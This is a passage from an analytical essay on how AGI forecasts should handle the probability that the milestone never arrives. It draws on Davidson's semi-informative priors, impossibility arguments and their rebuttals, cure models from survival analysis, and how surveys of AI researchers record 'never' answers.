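With a = 9 and t = 3, this is 75%, which leaves the essay's 25% chance of an advance within three years. The declining rate in the table uses a = 16. This curve has a much heavier tail than a constant yearly rate. If both have a median of sixteen years, 4% of the lump still has no date by 2100 under the constant rate, compared with 18% under Lindy's Law. The essay presents the rule as an upper bound on the wait because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI will increasingly help them.

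The rule is crude. By the essay's dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied Lindy's Law in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years, but the breakthrough came the next year. The next advance as big as language models may also not reach the milestone, so the rate needs to be lowered to account for paradigms that fall short.

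If current methods would need more computation than evolution used, intelligence is probably harder to build than most people expect, and a good enough replacement for those methods is probably harder to find. The assumed rate of finding a replacement therefore needs a further discount in these worlds, because the average across all possible worlds is too high for them.

The rate may also depend on whether scaling still works. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI companies will ignore alternatives while larger language models keep improving, then try every proposal they have as soon as progress stops. If so, h is low today and would jump after a stall. A replacement could follow quickly because the companies would already own enough computing power to scale it up. In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Kokotajlo raises the option of giving each year some chance of a new paradigm that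 changes the slope of the time-horizon trend. That fits a trend-based model better than a sudden arrival does.

### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

The most ambitious argument for putting a large lump of probability on "never" comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine with human-like intelligence is possible in principle. But they argue that no learning method, present or future, can produce one from data in a realistic amount of time.

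They imagine an engineer with perfect data about what people do in different situations. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed size, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the behaviours a person might show in s. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The engineer only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

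The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees examples from a distribution and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. If a fast method for learning human-like behaviour existed, the solver could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If that program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist. The learning method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

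van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. Impressive systems don't count against this, in their view, because rigorous tests keep exposing differences that casual ones miss. In a timeline model, their claim would put the requirement above any conceivable supply ceiling. It would also close the second route, since it covers future methods as well.

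Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof switches to a different learning problem partway through. The engineer's data come from human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour has structure that most distributions lack, so a method might learn it well and still fail on the puzzle. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

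Guerzhoy tests the argument by applying it to a different task. The same steps would "prove" that no method can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, even though that task is trivially easy. A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method has built-in assumptions that suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that his reply doesn't prove that learning human-like intelligence is feasible. A version of the reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof.

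This reply looks correct, so the theorem gives little reason to raise the probability of "never". The theorem also fits poorly with the milestones that forecasters use, because an AI could automate coding or transform the economy while behaving quite unlike a person. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that their result extends to abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, but the extension depends on the same step in the proof.

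In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) raises a further problem for the belief that no feasible process can produce human-level language, which is that physical processes on Earth did produce it. Either the task is feasible, which might mean that a widely believed conjecture about hard problems (P ≠ NP) is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A modeller who takes the second option needs a much larger correction for evolutionary luck than Erdil's six orders of magnitude.

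### Impossibility and the definition of the milestone

*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, a paper from January 2026, bases its argument on incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system of a certain strength can't prove some true statements. Its example is Kruskal's tree theorem, which mathematicians can prove but the logic it attributes to computers can't. The paper acknowledges that a computer could check a proof of the theorem in set theory. But a program that lists every valid proof in set theory would eventually reach this one, so the obstacle is time, not computability. The paper's evidence on abstract reasoning comes from GPT-4, which is several generations old.

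Some impossibility results are true but concern a milestone that few forecasters have in mind. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) considers AGI defined as the capacity to learn any task from data. Averaged over every possible task, all learning algorithms do equally well, so one that does better than average on some tasks must do worse on others. AGI in this sense will never exist, and people don't have it either. At the other extreme, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an article's argument that the machines Turing envisioned have already arrived. The probability of "never" could be 100% or zero depending on the definition, so forecasters have to define AGI before they assign a probability.

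For a milestone such as automated coding, the case for impossibility in principle is weak, and 1% or 2% seems generous.

### Researchers who think language models lack something

Many well-known sceptics make a narrower claim. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. In a January interview summarised by NYU (2026), he warned that the industry's focus on these models could stall progress towards systems that understand the physical world. Marcus (2025) called it "delusional" to expect the current paradigm to be close to AGI.

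Their reasons concern how these systems learn. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. LeCun wants systems with a "world model", an internal picture of how actions lead to consequences. The evidence on whether language models develop one is mixed. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Another predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its implied map contained impossible routes.

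Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, goes further and doubts that language models can ever invent truly new ideas. He compares them to a net that still has holes however densely you weave it. He proposes combining them with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules.

All of these are claims about a generation of methods. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments into claims that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable from feasible amounts of data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computational process at all. He finds that surprisingly many are about learnability. He includes LeCun's argument among these because a large enough network could probably represent a world model, but whether it can learn one from text is an open question.

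The sceptics' behaviour also suggests that they don't mean "never". LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to language models. So has Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human data. A forecaster who agrees with these researchers should assign a large probability to language models failing and a fairly high rate to the second route.

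Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, according to Transformer. Suppose, pessimistically, that it needs two, that researchers find them one after the other, and that each has a median wait of nine years at a constant rate. The median wait for both is then about 22 years, and the chance that researchers still lack at least one in 2100 is about 2%. Half of the forecast depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, but only about 1% of its probability falls after 2100. Using Lindy's Law for the waits instead of a constant rate would leave considerably more probability after 2100.

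### The record of supposed limits

People who give "never" a small probability mostly argue from experience. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that the last decade had been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dates currently debated range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the later ones come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail.

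Kokotajlo takes seriously that current systems don't keep learning after training the way people do and that they need much more data. He wouldn't be surprised if progress so far on both had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he doubts that AI needs to match people on either before it can automate most AI research, and he expects new paradigms to follow soon after that. His 6% probability that there will still be no AGI in 2050 comes from the same forecast. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

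This record is good evidence against confident claims that a particular ability is out of reach. It is weaker evidence that no necessary ability is missing, because a milestone that requires many abilities can fail for lack of one. It is also weaker evidence about 2020 methods than it might seem, because some of the progress came from techniques developed since then, such as training models to reason step by step before they answer. Whether that was a new paradigm or an improvement to the old one depends on how the forecaster defines a generation of methods. Either way, the record supports a high rate of useful new ideas at least as well as it supports a small lump.

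### Outcomes that a forecast excludes by assumption

Lifland and Jurkovic's *AI 2027* timelines forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe (such as a pandemic, a solar flare or a nuclear war), no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant disruption to supply chains. It therefore includes no separate probability that war or regulation prevents AI from arriving. Quoting its dates without these conditions truncates the forecast, because the excluded futures contain many of the late arrivals and most of the ways AI might never arrive.

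The effect is larger for late dates because there is more time for something to go wrong. Suppose the running example has a 2% chance each year of an event that stops AI development permanently. A run due after one year loses 2% of its probability, while a run due after nine years loses 17%. The chance that the milestone ever arrives falls from 82.3% to about 75%. A second route that succeeds at 2% a year would face the same 2% yearly risk of being stopped, so only about half of the lump would ever reach the milestone.

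Lifland and Jurkovic also give an "all-things-considered" forecast that adjusts for factors outside their models. Lifland's median in this forecast is 2030, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the two models, and his 90th percentile is after 2050. The text lists geopolitics and macroeconomics among these factors, but the caption on the opening chart still rules out catastrophes and slowdowns. Readers can't tell whether the probability after 2050 includes the possibility of war, so adding a separate allowance for war may count it twice.

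General adjustments for unknown problems can cause the same confusion. In December 2025, Lifland raised his 90th percentile for automated coding from the model's 2062 to 2085 to allow for model errors and data shortages. A modeller who starts from 2085 and then adds a lump of probability for a missing idea should check that the adjustment doesn't already cover that possibility.

Some slowdowns would delay the milestone without preventing it. Suppose a law made companies wait 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Five such waits would add only about 15 months. In the running example, that would move the median from 5.5 years to about 6.7 and leave the 17.7% unchanged. An indefinite ban would need its own probability and a guess at how long it would last.

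## Updating the probability of "never" as evidence arrives

A forecaster who has chosen a probability of "never" has to revise it for as long as the milestone doesn't arrive. In the running example, the probability starts at 17.7%. If supply grows on schedule, each year without the milestone rules out more of the lower requirements, so those above the supply ceiling become a larger share of what remains. The probability of "never" rises to 22.9% after three years, 31.7% after five and 51.4% after seven.

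This is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let w be the starting probability of "never", and let s be the chance that a milestone which does arrive eventually would still be missing today. The updated probability is

w / (w + (1 − w) × s)

After five years in the example, s is 46.4%, because slightly more than half of the runs with a date would have reached it by then. The probability of "never" moves quickly because all those dates fall within nine years. If the possible dates stretched over centuries, s would stay close to 1 after five years and the probability would barely change.

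### A model that counts years of failure

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applies this reasoning to the whole history of AI research. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. It describes someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference founded the field, and who heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived.

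In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic way to estimate such a chance, adds one virtual (imaginary) success and one virtual failure to the record, so after 64 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, but it implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten.

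Davidson kept the one virtual success and added more virtual failures. With N − 1 of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, which he called the first-trial probability. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives

(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + n − 2)/(N + n − 1) = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)

because every other term cancels. This is the chance of n failures in a row if AGI is possible.

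The number of virtual successes determines how much each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example that starts from a yearly chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

### Adding a weight on "impossible"

Every version of the model so far has AGI arriving eventually if the effort continues. To allow for the alternative, Davidson gave an initial weight w to "AGI is impossible", under which failure is certain every year. The updated weight after n failures is then

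w / (w + (1 − w) × (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n))

He calculated the results for w = 20% and the 64 years up to 2020.

| First-trial probability | Updated weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036 if w = 20% | AGI by 2036 if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/200 | 25% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
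| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

The 20% weight has to be updated along with the yearly chance of success. Davidson shows why with a button that is either dead or has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound. If they never revise the weights, they give the second and third presses 25% as well, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. This contradicts their belief that the button has a 50% chance of being dead, which limits the chance of ever hearing a sound to 50%. A silent press therefore has to raise the probability that the button is dead, in this case to two-thirds after the first press.

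### Why early optimism ends in pessimism

Someone who gave AGI a one-in-ten chance in 1956 should have given it an 88% chance of arriving by 2020, assuming it was possible at all. Failure over those 64 years therefore had a 12% chance if AGI is possible and was certain if it is impossible. The odds that AGI is impossible start at 1 to 4, and this evidence multiplies them by about 8, to roughly 2 to 1. For someone who started at one in a thousand, the same failure had a 94% chance even if AGI is possible, so the odds barely change.

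Two effects therefore work against each other in the chance of AGI by 2036, which is

(1 − updated weight) × 16 / (N + 79)

A higher first-trial probability raises the chance of success in the next 16 years if AGI is possible, but it also raises the updated weight on "impossible". With w at 20%, the chance by 2036 peaks at 8.2%, when the first-trial probability is 1/33. Raising the first-trial probability further lowers the forecast. At Laplace's 1/2, the weight on "impossible" reaches 94% and the chance by 2036 drops to 1.1%.

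Davidson thought that updates towards "impossible" as large as those in the last rows of the table were implausible, and took this as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. A forecaster could instead start with a smaller w, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible. With w at 2% and a first-trial probability of 1/10, the updated weight is only 14%.

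The size of the update also depends on what counts as a trial. If each 1% increase in the largest training run is a trial, many trials had already failed by 2020 because spending on computation grew so fast. In one aggressive version of this model, the weight on "impossible" rises from 20% to 50%, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 22% to 11%. Another version starts counting only when developers first used 10^21 FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. Few trials had failed by 2020 in that version, so the weight rises only to 22%.

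This choice seems to matter more than the exact value of w. If nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1970, the failure to build it that year is no evidence that it is impossible.

### The forecasts of 2021

For his final estimates, Davidson combined several definitions of a trial and gave "impossible" an initial weight of 10% or 20%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
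| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These numbers are now of historical interest. They were deliberately calculated without considering what AI systems could do, and Davidson's later model, which starts from computation, had a median AGI year of 2043. But they show that "never" may account for little of a late forecast. In the central case, 80% of the probability falls after 2100 or on no date, although the initial weight on "impossible" was only 10%. Most of that 80% is spread over dates after 2100.

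### What waiting cannot settle

If a model with a long tail and a model that assigns some probability to "impossible" make nearly the same predictions, waiting won't distinguish them. The table below compares two versions of the calendar-year model. One gives "impossible" an initial weight of 20% and has a first-trial probability of 1/300. The other gives it no weight but treats AGI as somewhat harder, with a first-trial probability of 1/415.

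| | 20% on "impossible", 1/300 | Nothing on "impossible", 1/415 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 64 failures | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| AGI by 2036 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| AGI by 2100 | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| AGI within 1,000 years of 2020 | 56% | 68% |
| AGI ever | 77% | 100% |

The record up to 2020 favours the second version by less than 1%, and the two versions' forecasts for this century differ by half a percentage point, so either works for forecasting a date before 2100. They differ much more on the probability that AGI is possible, which is 77% in the version with a lump and 100% in the other. Another eighty years of failure would hardly help anyone choose between them. In the version with a lump, those years would raise the weight on "impossible" from 23% to 27%.

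The shape of the tail also depends on the assumed number of virtual successes. Davidson considered half a virtual success about as reasonable as one. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one. He wrote that he had no strong intuitions about probabilities that far out.

### The same problem in medicine

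Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1940s, because some cancer patients relapse late and others never do. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the standard approach to a 1949 paper by J. W. Boag. He proposed that treatment permanently cures a share of patients, while the rest remain at risk. If c is the cured share and S_u(t) is the probability that an uncured patient has had no relapse by time t, the share of all patients without a relapse is

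S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t)

This is called a mixture cure model. Davidson's model has the same form, with w in place of c and (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n) in place of S_u(t). A patient who is still well at time t has probability c / S(t) of being cured, which is the formula for the updated weight.

In Boag's data on 121 women with breast cancer, the survival curve levels off with about 30% still alive. The 95% confidence interval for the cured share is 19% to 48%. Few deaths occurred after 90 months, but one patient died after more than 120, so even two years without a death would not have proved that the deaths were over.

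For a curve to reveal c, the study has to last long enough. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, state the condition as

τ_F ≤ τ_G

where τ_F is the latest time at which an uncured patient could have the event and τ_G is the longest possible follow-up. If the study ends too early, a patient who is still well at the end may be cured or may relapse the following year. Nothing in the data separates these cases, so the cured share has no unique estimate.

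A short calculation shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a study ends after five years with 40% of the patients still well. For any c between 0 and 40%, the curve

S_u(t) = (S(t) − c) / (1 − c)

reproduces the data exactly. Perhaps 40% of the patients are cured and every uncured patient has already relapsed. Perhaps 20% are cured and a quarter of the uncured patients have yet to relapse. Or perhaps nobody is cured.

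A statistician can get a single estimate of c by assuming a shape for S_u. If relapse times follow a Weibull or log-normal distribution, for example, only one value of c fits the complete curve. But a short study shows only the beginning of that curve, and Maller and colleagues report that many combinations of c and S_u then fit almost equally well. Some newer methods extrapolate the tail using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. These methods can correct the estimate, provided the true tail belongs to the family they assume.

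*Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) explains that analysts who wrongly believe a study was long enough overestimate the cured share, because they count patients who will relapse as cured. A forecaster who thinks seventy years of AI research was long enough would overestimate the probability of "never" for the same reason.

### How long would be long enough?

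Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a test called RECeUS, which divides S_u by S at the end of the study. The follow-up passes if the ratio is below 0.05, which means that few of the patients who are still well are uncured. In a leukaemia trial with 261 patients and up to 7.3 years of follow-up, the estimated cured share was 32% and the ratio was 0.006.

Davidson's model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and w at 20% has a ratio of 0.96 after 64 years. The ratio would fall below 0.05 only after about 28,000 years of failure. The test is meant for fitted curves, not for one forecaster's assumptions, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how far the model is from that threshold. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) likewise requires follow-up to continue until S_u is close to zero.

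Forecasters are also worse off than doctors because they have only one history to observe, so they can't plot a survival curve. In a trial with hundreds of patients, a flat end to the curve is at least a hint that some patients are cured. The likelihood of a single history without AGI is c + (1 − c) × S_u, which is highest when c is 100%, whatever S_u looks like. Any estimate of c below 100% therefore comes from the prior.

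Even a clear plateau in a large sample can mislead. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients, none of them cured, whose risk rose and fell in waves. When they ended the study during a quiet period, the standard tests indicated both a cured share and sufficient follow-up, and the fitted model put the cured share at about 55%. When they extended the study to the next quiet period, the data passed the tests again, and the estimate fell to 25%.

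AI progress might also come in waves if it depends on occasional new paradigms. A decade without a breakthrough would then look like evidence of a limit until the next wave arrived.

### Evidence from partial progress

Partial progress is much more informative than the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. In Davidson's model, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and w at 20%, six more years without AGI after 2020 raise the weight on "impossible" from 23.3% to 23.6%. The result would be the same whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or was now close to AGI.

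Take the 10% that Cotra placed in 2020 on the methods of the time failing even with more computation than evolution used. To update it, a forecaster compares how probable today's capabilities were in each case:

likelihood ratio = P(capabilities, if 2020 methods can't reach the milestone) / P(capabilities, if they can)

The new odds of "never" are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI as capable as today's had a 30% chance of existing by late 2026 if the methods could eventually reach the milestone being forecast, and a 6% chance if they couldn't. The ratio is 1/5, so the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:45, and the probability of "never" falls from 10% to 2.2%. The update depends only on the ratio, so it doesn't matter that the capabilities were unlikely in both cases.

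| Starting probability | Ratio 1/2 | Ratio 1/5 | Ratio 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

There is good evidence for a ratio well below 1. By early 2025 the best AI had nearly matched the median person on RE-Bench, and the time horizons that METR measures were doubling every few months. GPT-6 Astra's training run used fourteen orders of magnitude less computation than evolution. If these methods would fail even with as much computation as evolution used, we would expect a run of that size to achieve much less than it did.

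These results are correlated, however, because a model that gets better at coding tends to do better on all coding benchmarks. Multiplying a ratio of 1/2 for each of ten benchmarks would give 1/1024 for what may be one piece of evidence. It is safer to judge the results together.

Progress from techniques newer than 2020 is weaker evidence about the old methods, so it moves the ratio closer to 1. It is also a reason to raise h, the yearly rate at which a new paradigm moves probability out of the undated lump. Less probability therefore ends up without a date, whether the progress came from old or new techniques.

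### Why a harder milestone gains less

A single ratio for the whole 10% is too crude, because methods can fail in different ways. Suppose 4 of the 10 percentage points cover methods that get stuck on any long and complex task, including coding. The other 6 cover methods that can master coding but lack something that transformative AI needs, such as the ability to keep learning on the job.

Now suppose today's capabilities were a tenth as likely under the 4 points as under the 90 points for methods that succeed, and just as likely under the 6. The 4 points shrink to 0.4, the 6 stay as they are, and the total falls from 100 to 96.4. Rescaling gives

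(0.4 + 6) / 96.4 = 6.6%

for transformative AI. For automated coding, which needs only the abilities that the 6 points allow, the chance of failure falls from 4% to 0.4%. The same evidence cuts one probability by a factor of ten and the other by a third.

How far the 6 points should fall depends on whether success at one ability makes success at another more likely. Davidson tried a model in which AGI requires several independent abilities, each with its own unknown difficulty. He gave each a first-trial probability of 1/2 and assumed that 64 years of effort had failed to achieve any of them.

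| Abilities still missing in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

The results are the same whether AGI needs three abilities in total or needs 1,000, of which researchers have already achieved 997. Because the model assumes the abilities are independent, the 997 successes are no evidence about the other three. Davidson pointed to this as a sign of how strong the assumption is. It looks too strong for current AI, since similar networks and training methods have worked for text, images and code, and techniques from one area have often overcome obstacles in another. It is therefore reasonable to reduce the 6 points somewhat, though a missing ability that nobody has made progress on should keep most of its probability.

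### Why prevention is different

Better AI is hardly evidence that nuclear war has become less likely, so the likelihood ratio for a "never" caused by nuclear war is about 1. For a ban, the ratio may be above 1, because governments have more reason to restrict a technology that is close to working. If today's capabilities were 1.5 times as likely in worlds that end in a ban as in worlds that don't, a 10% probability of a ban would rise to about 14%.

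Faster progress in capabilities does indirectly lower the chance of prevention, because it leaves less time for a permanent stop to happen. With the same 2% yearly risk of a permanent stop as before, evidence that moves a milestone from ten years away to five cuts the chance that something stops it from 18% to 10%.

A stop also changes what we can infer from later years. Putter and Andersen illustrate this with 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that ignored those deaths estimated that 87% of patients over 30 were cured, against 84% of younger patients. In fact, older patients more often died before they could relapse. Putter and Andersen recommend modelling death as a competing risk, an event that prevents the one under study, instead of treating the absence of relapse as a cure.

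A modeller should treat a ban on AI research in the same way. If a treaty stopped all work in 2030, a model that counts calendar years as trials would keep recording failures and slowly raise its weight on "impossible", even though nobody was trying. Counting researcher-years or growth in computation avoids this, because a year without research adds no trials.

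## Asking people for open-ended forecasts

Modelers can count the simulation runs that produce no date, but people who think the milestone may never arrive can report that only if the question allows it. Some of the best-known surveys of AI researchers give them very little opportunity to do so.

### What each form of question can record

Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that a milestone arrives by 2100, 5% that it arrives later and 20% that it never does. The table shows how much of this view the organisers would learn from each of four common forms of question.

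| Form of question | The forecaster's answer | What the organisers learn about the 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | two years, and no true answer for 90% | that it is at least 10%, if the form accepts "never" |
| Chance of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | three probabilities, the last one 75% | that it is at most 25% |
| Probability for each period, with "never" as one of the options | 20% on "never" | the exact figure |
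| A curve over dates up to 2100, with an open upper end | 25% beyond the end | that it is at most 25% |

The most harmful form asks for the 90% year and accepts only numbers. A forecaster who thinks the chance of "never" is above 10% has no such year, so they have to skip the question or invent a distant date, and nobody can tell an invented date from a sincere one.

Some polls let each person pick a single option from a list that includes "never". Our forecaster would pick a period before 2100, so the poll would not record the 20%. Someone who gives "never" 60% would pick "never", and the poll would not record their other 40%. The share of people who choose "never" can therefore be much higher or lower than the average probability of "never".

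### Polls that offered "never"

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 with a "never" box beside each date. They wrote to participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, and 170 of 549 people replied. The milestone was a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, then choose the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The menu of years ran from 2012 to 5000.

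| Chance of the milestone | Median year | Mean year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 people (16.5%) |

Someone who ticks "never" at the 90% level thinks the chance of the milestone arriving will never get that high, so they put the chance that it never arrives at 10% or more. Ticking "never" at the 50% level implies a chance of at least 50%, and at the 10% level at least 90%. If everyone answered consistently, 142 people gave "never" at most 10%, 21 gave it between 10% and 50%, five gave it between 50% and 90%, and two gave it at least 90%. The average probability of "never" would then be between 4% and 18%. That range is wide, but it is more than can be learned from most surveys. It excludes the risk of wars and other disruptions, which the question told people to ignore.

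Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If that includes the medians, as seems likely, about 42% of all respondents, rather than half, gave the milestone a 90% chance by 2075. The omission hardly matters at the 50% level, where 48% of all respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance by 2040.

Leaving out the "never" answers can move the mean in the wrong direction. A respondent who chose the year 5000 at the 90% level added about 20 years to the mean. If that person had become more pessimistic and ticked "never" instead, the mean would have been about 20 years earlier.

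In an earlier question in the same survey, about which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, 17.8% of respondents chose the option that no method ever will. Anyone who believed this should also have ticked "never" at the 10% level, but only two people did. Some respondents must have misread one of the questions or meant something weaker than they said, which is a reason to treat the survey's answers with caution.

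Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, where the audience voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". Only 14% chose "never" for understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought. The 41% who chose "never" for machines is ten times the share who did so at the 50% level a few years later, but the Dartmouth milestone was much harder, the audience was different, and each person had only one vote.

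When a survey has no "never" option, people who would have chosen it are hard to identify in the data. The computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues in 1972. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the percentages from his graph, which end with "more than 50 years" and add up to 62%. The other 38% may have thought "never", or they may not have answered.

In 2016, Oren Etzioni polled members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about superintelligence. According to BioEdge (2025), 92% placed it beyond the foreseeable horizon, including about 25% who said it would never happen, so about two-thirds thought it was very far off but possible. One member wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." If the last answer option had been "more than 25 years", that member would have been grouped with the 25% who said never.

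In 2025 a panel of the same association, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked researchers whether scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, and 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered only current approaches, though people sometimes quote the figure as a forecast that AGI won't arrive. A researcher who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2035 could have given the same answer. The figure is also a share of respondents, who could have meant a probability of 40% or 4% by "unlikely". At most, a modeller can infer that many researchers would put a high probability on current methods failing to produce AGI, but not how soon other methods might succeed.

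### What happens when the organisers fit a curve

The largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had no "never" option. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked half of them how many years it would take to reach each of three fixed probabilities, and asked the other half for the probability of arrival by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and published the average of all the fitted curves as the forecast.

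A gamma distribution has a density proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve in time. The total area under it is always 1, so the chance of arrival approaches 100% if t is large enough. No choice of k and θ leaves any probability on "never".

Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. The effect of the replacement on an individual forecast depends on how many of the three answers are "never".

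A hypothetical respondent might give 20 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. The team fitted gamma curves by minimising the squared errors in probability. For these answers, the fitted curve passes through the first two points and misses the third by 10 percentage points. It reaches 90% after a little under 300 years and is practically at 100% long before year 100,000,000. The curve therefore implies that the event will eventually happen, although the respondent gave at least a 10% chance that it never would.

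If someone gives 50 years for a 10% chance and "never" for both 50% and 90%, the best-fitting gamma curve is almost flat. It reaches only about a 15% chance of arrival after 1,000 years, which in practice preserves the "never". Gamma curves therefore preserve strong doubts fairly well but erase moderate ones.

Few people seem to have typed "never". In the raw answers on when machines could do every occupation, the mean wait for a 90% chance is about a million years, but the median is 100 years. One answer of 100,000,000 years in every hundred would produce a mean of that size, so about four of the roughly 390 people who answered this version probably typed "never" at the 90% level. By the same reasoning, about three did at the 50% level and two at the 10% level.

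That is 1% at the 90% level, compared with 16.5% in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Researchers may have become more optimistic in the decade between the surveys, but the later milestone was also harder. Much of the difference probably comes from the form, because ticking a box is easier than typing a word where the form asks for a number. Others may have skipped the question. The survey's most-skipped question asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. About 10% of those who saw it left it blank, compared with an average of 4%.

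Cleaning the data can also shorten the tail. Some people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023 from answers between 2000 and 3000. This is sensible for nearly everyone, but it would change a genuine answer of 2,500 years to 477.

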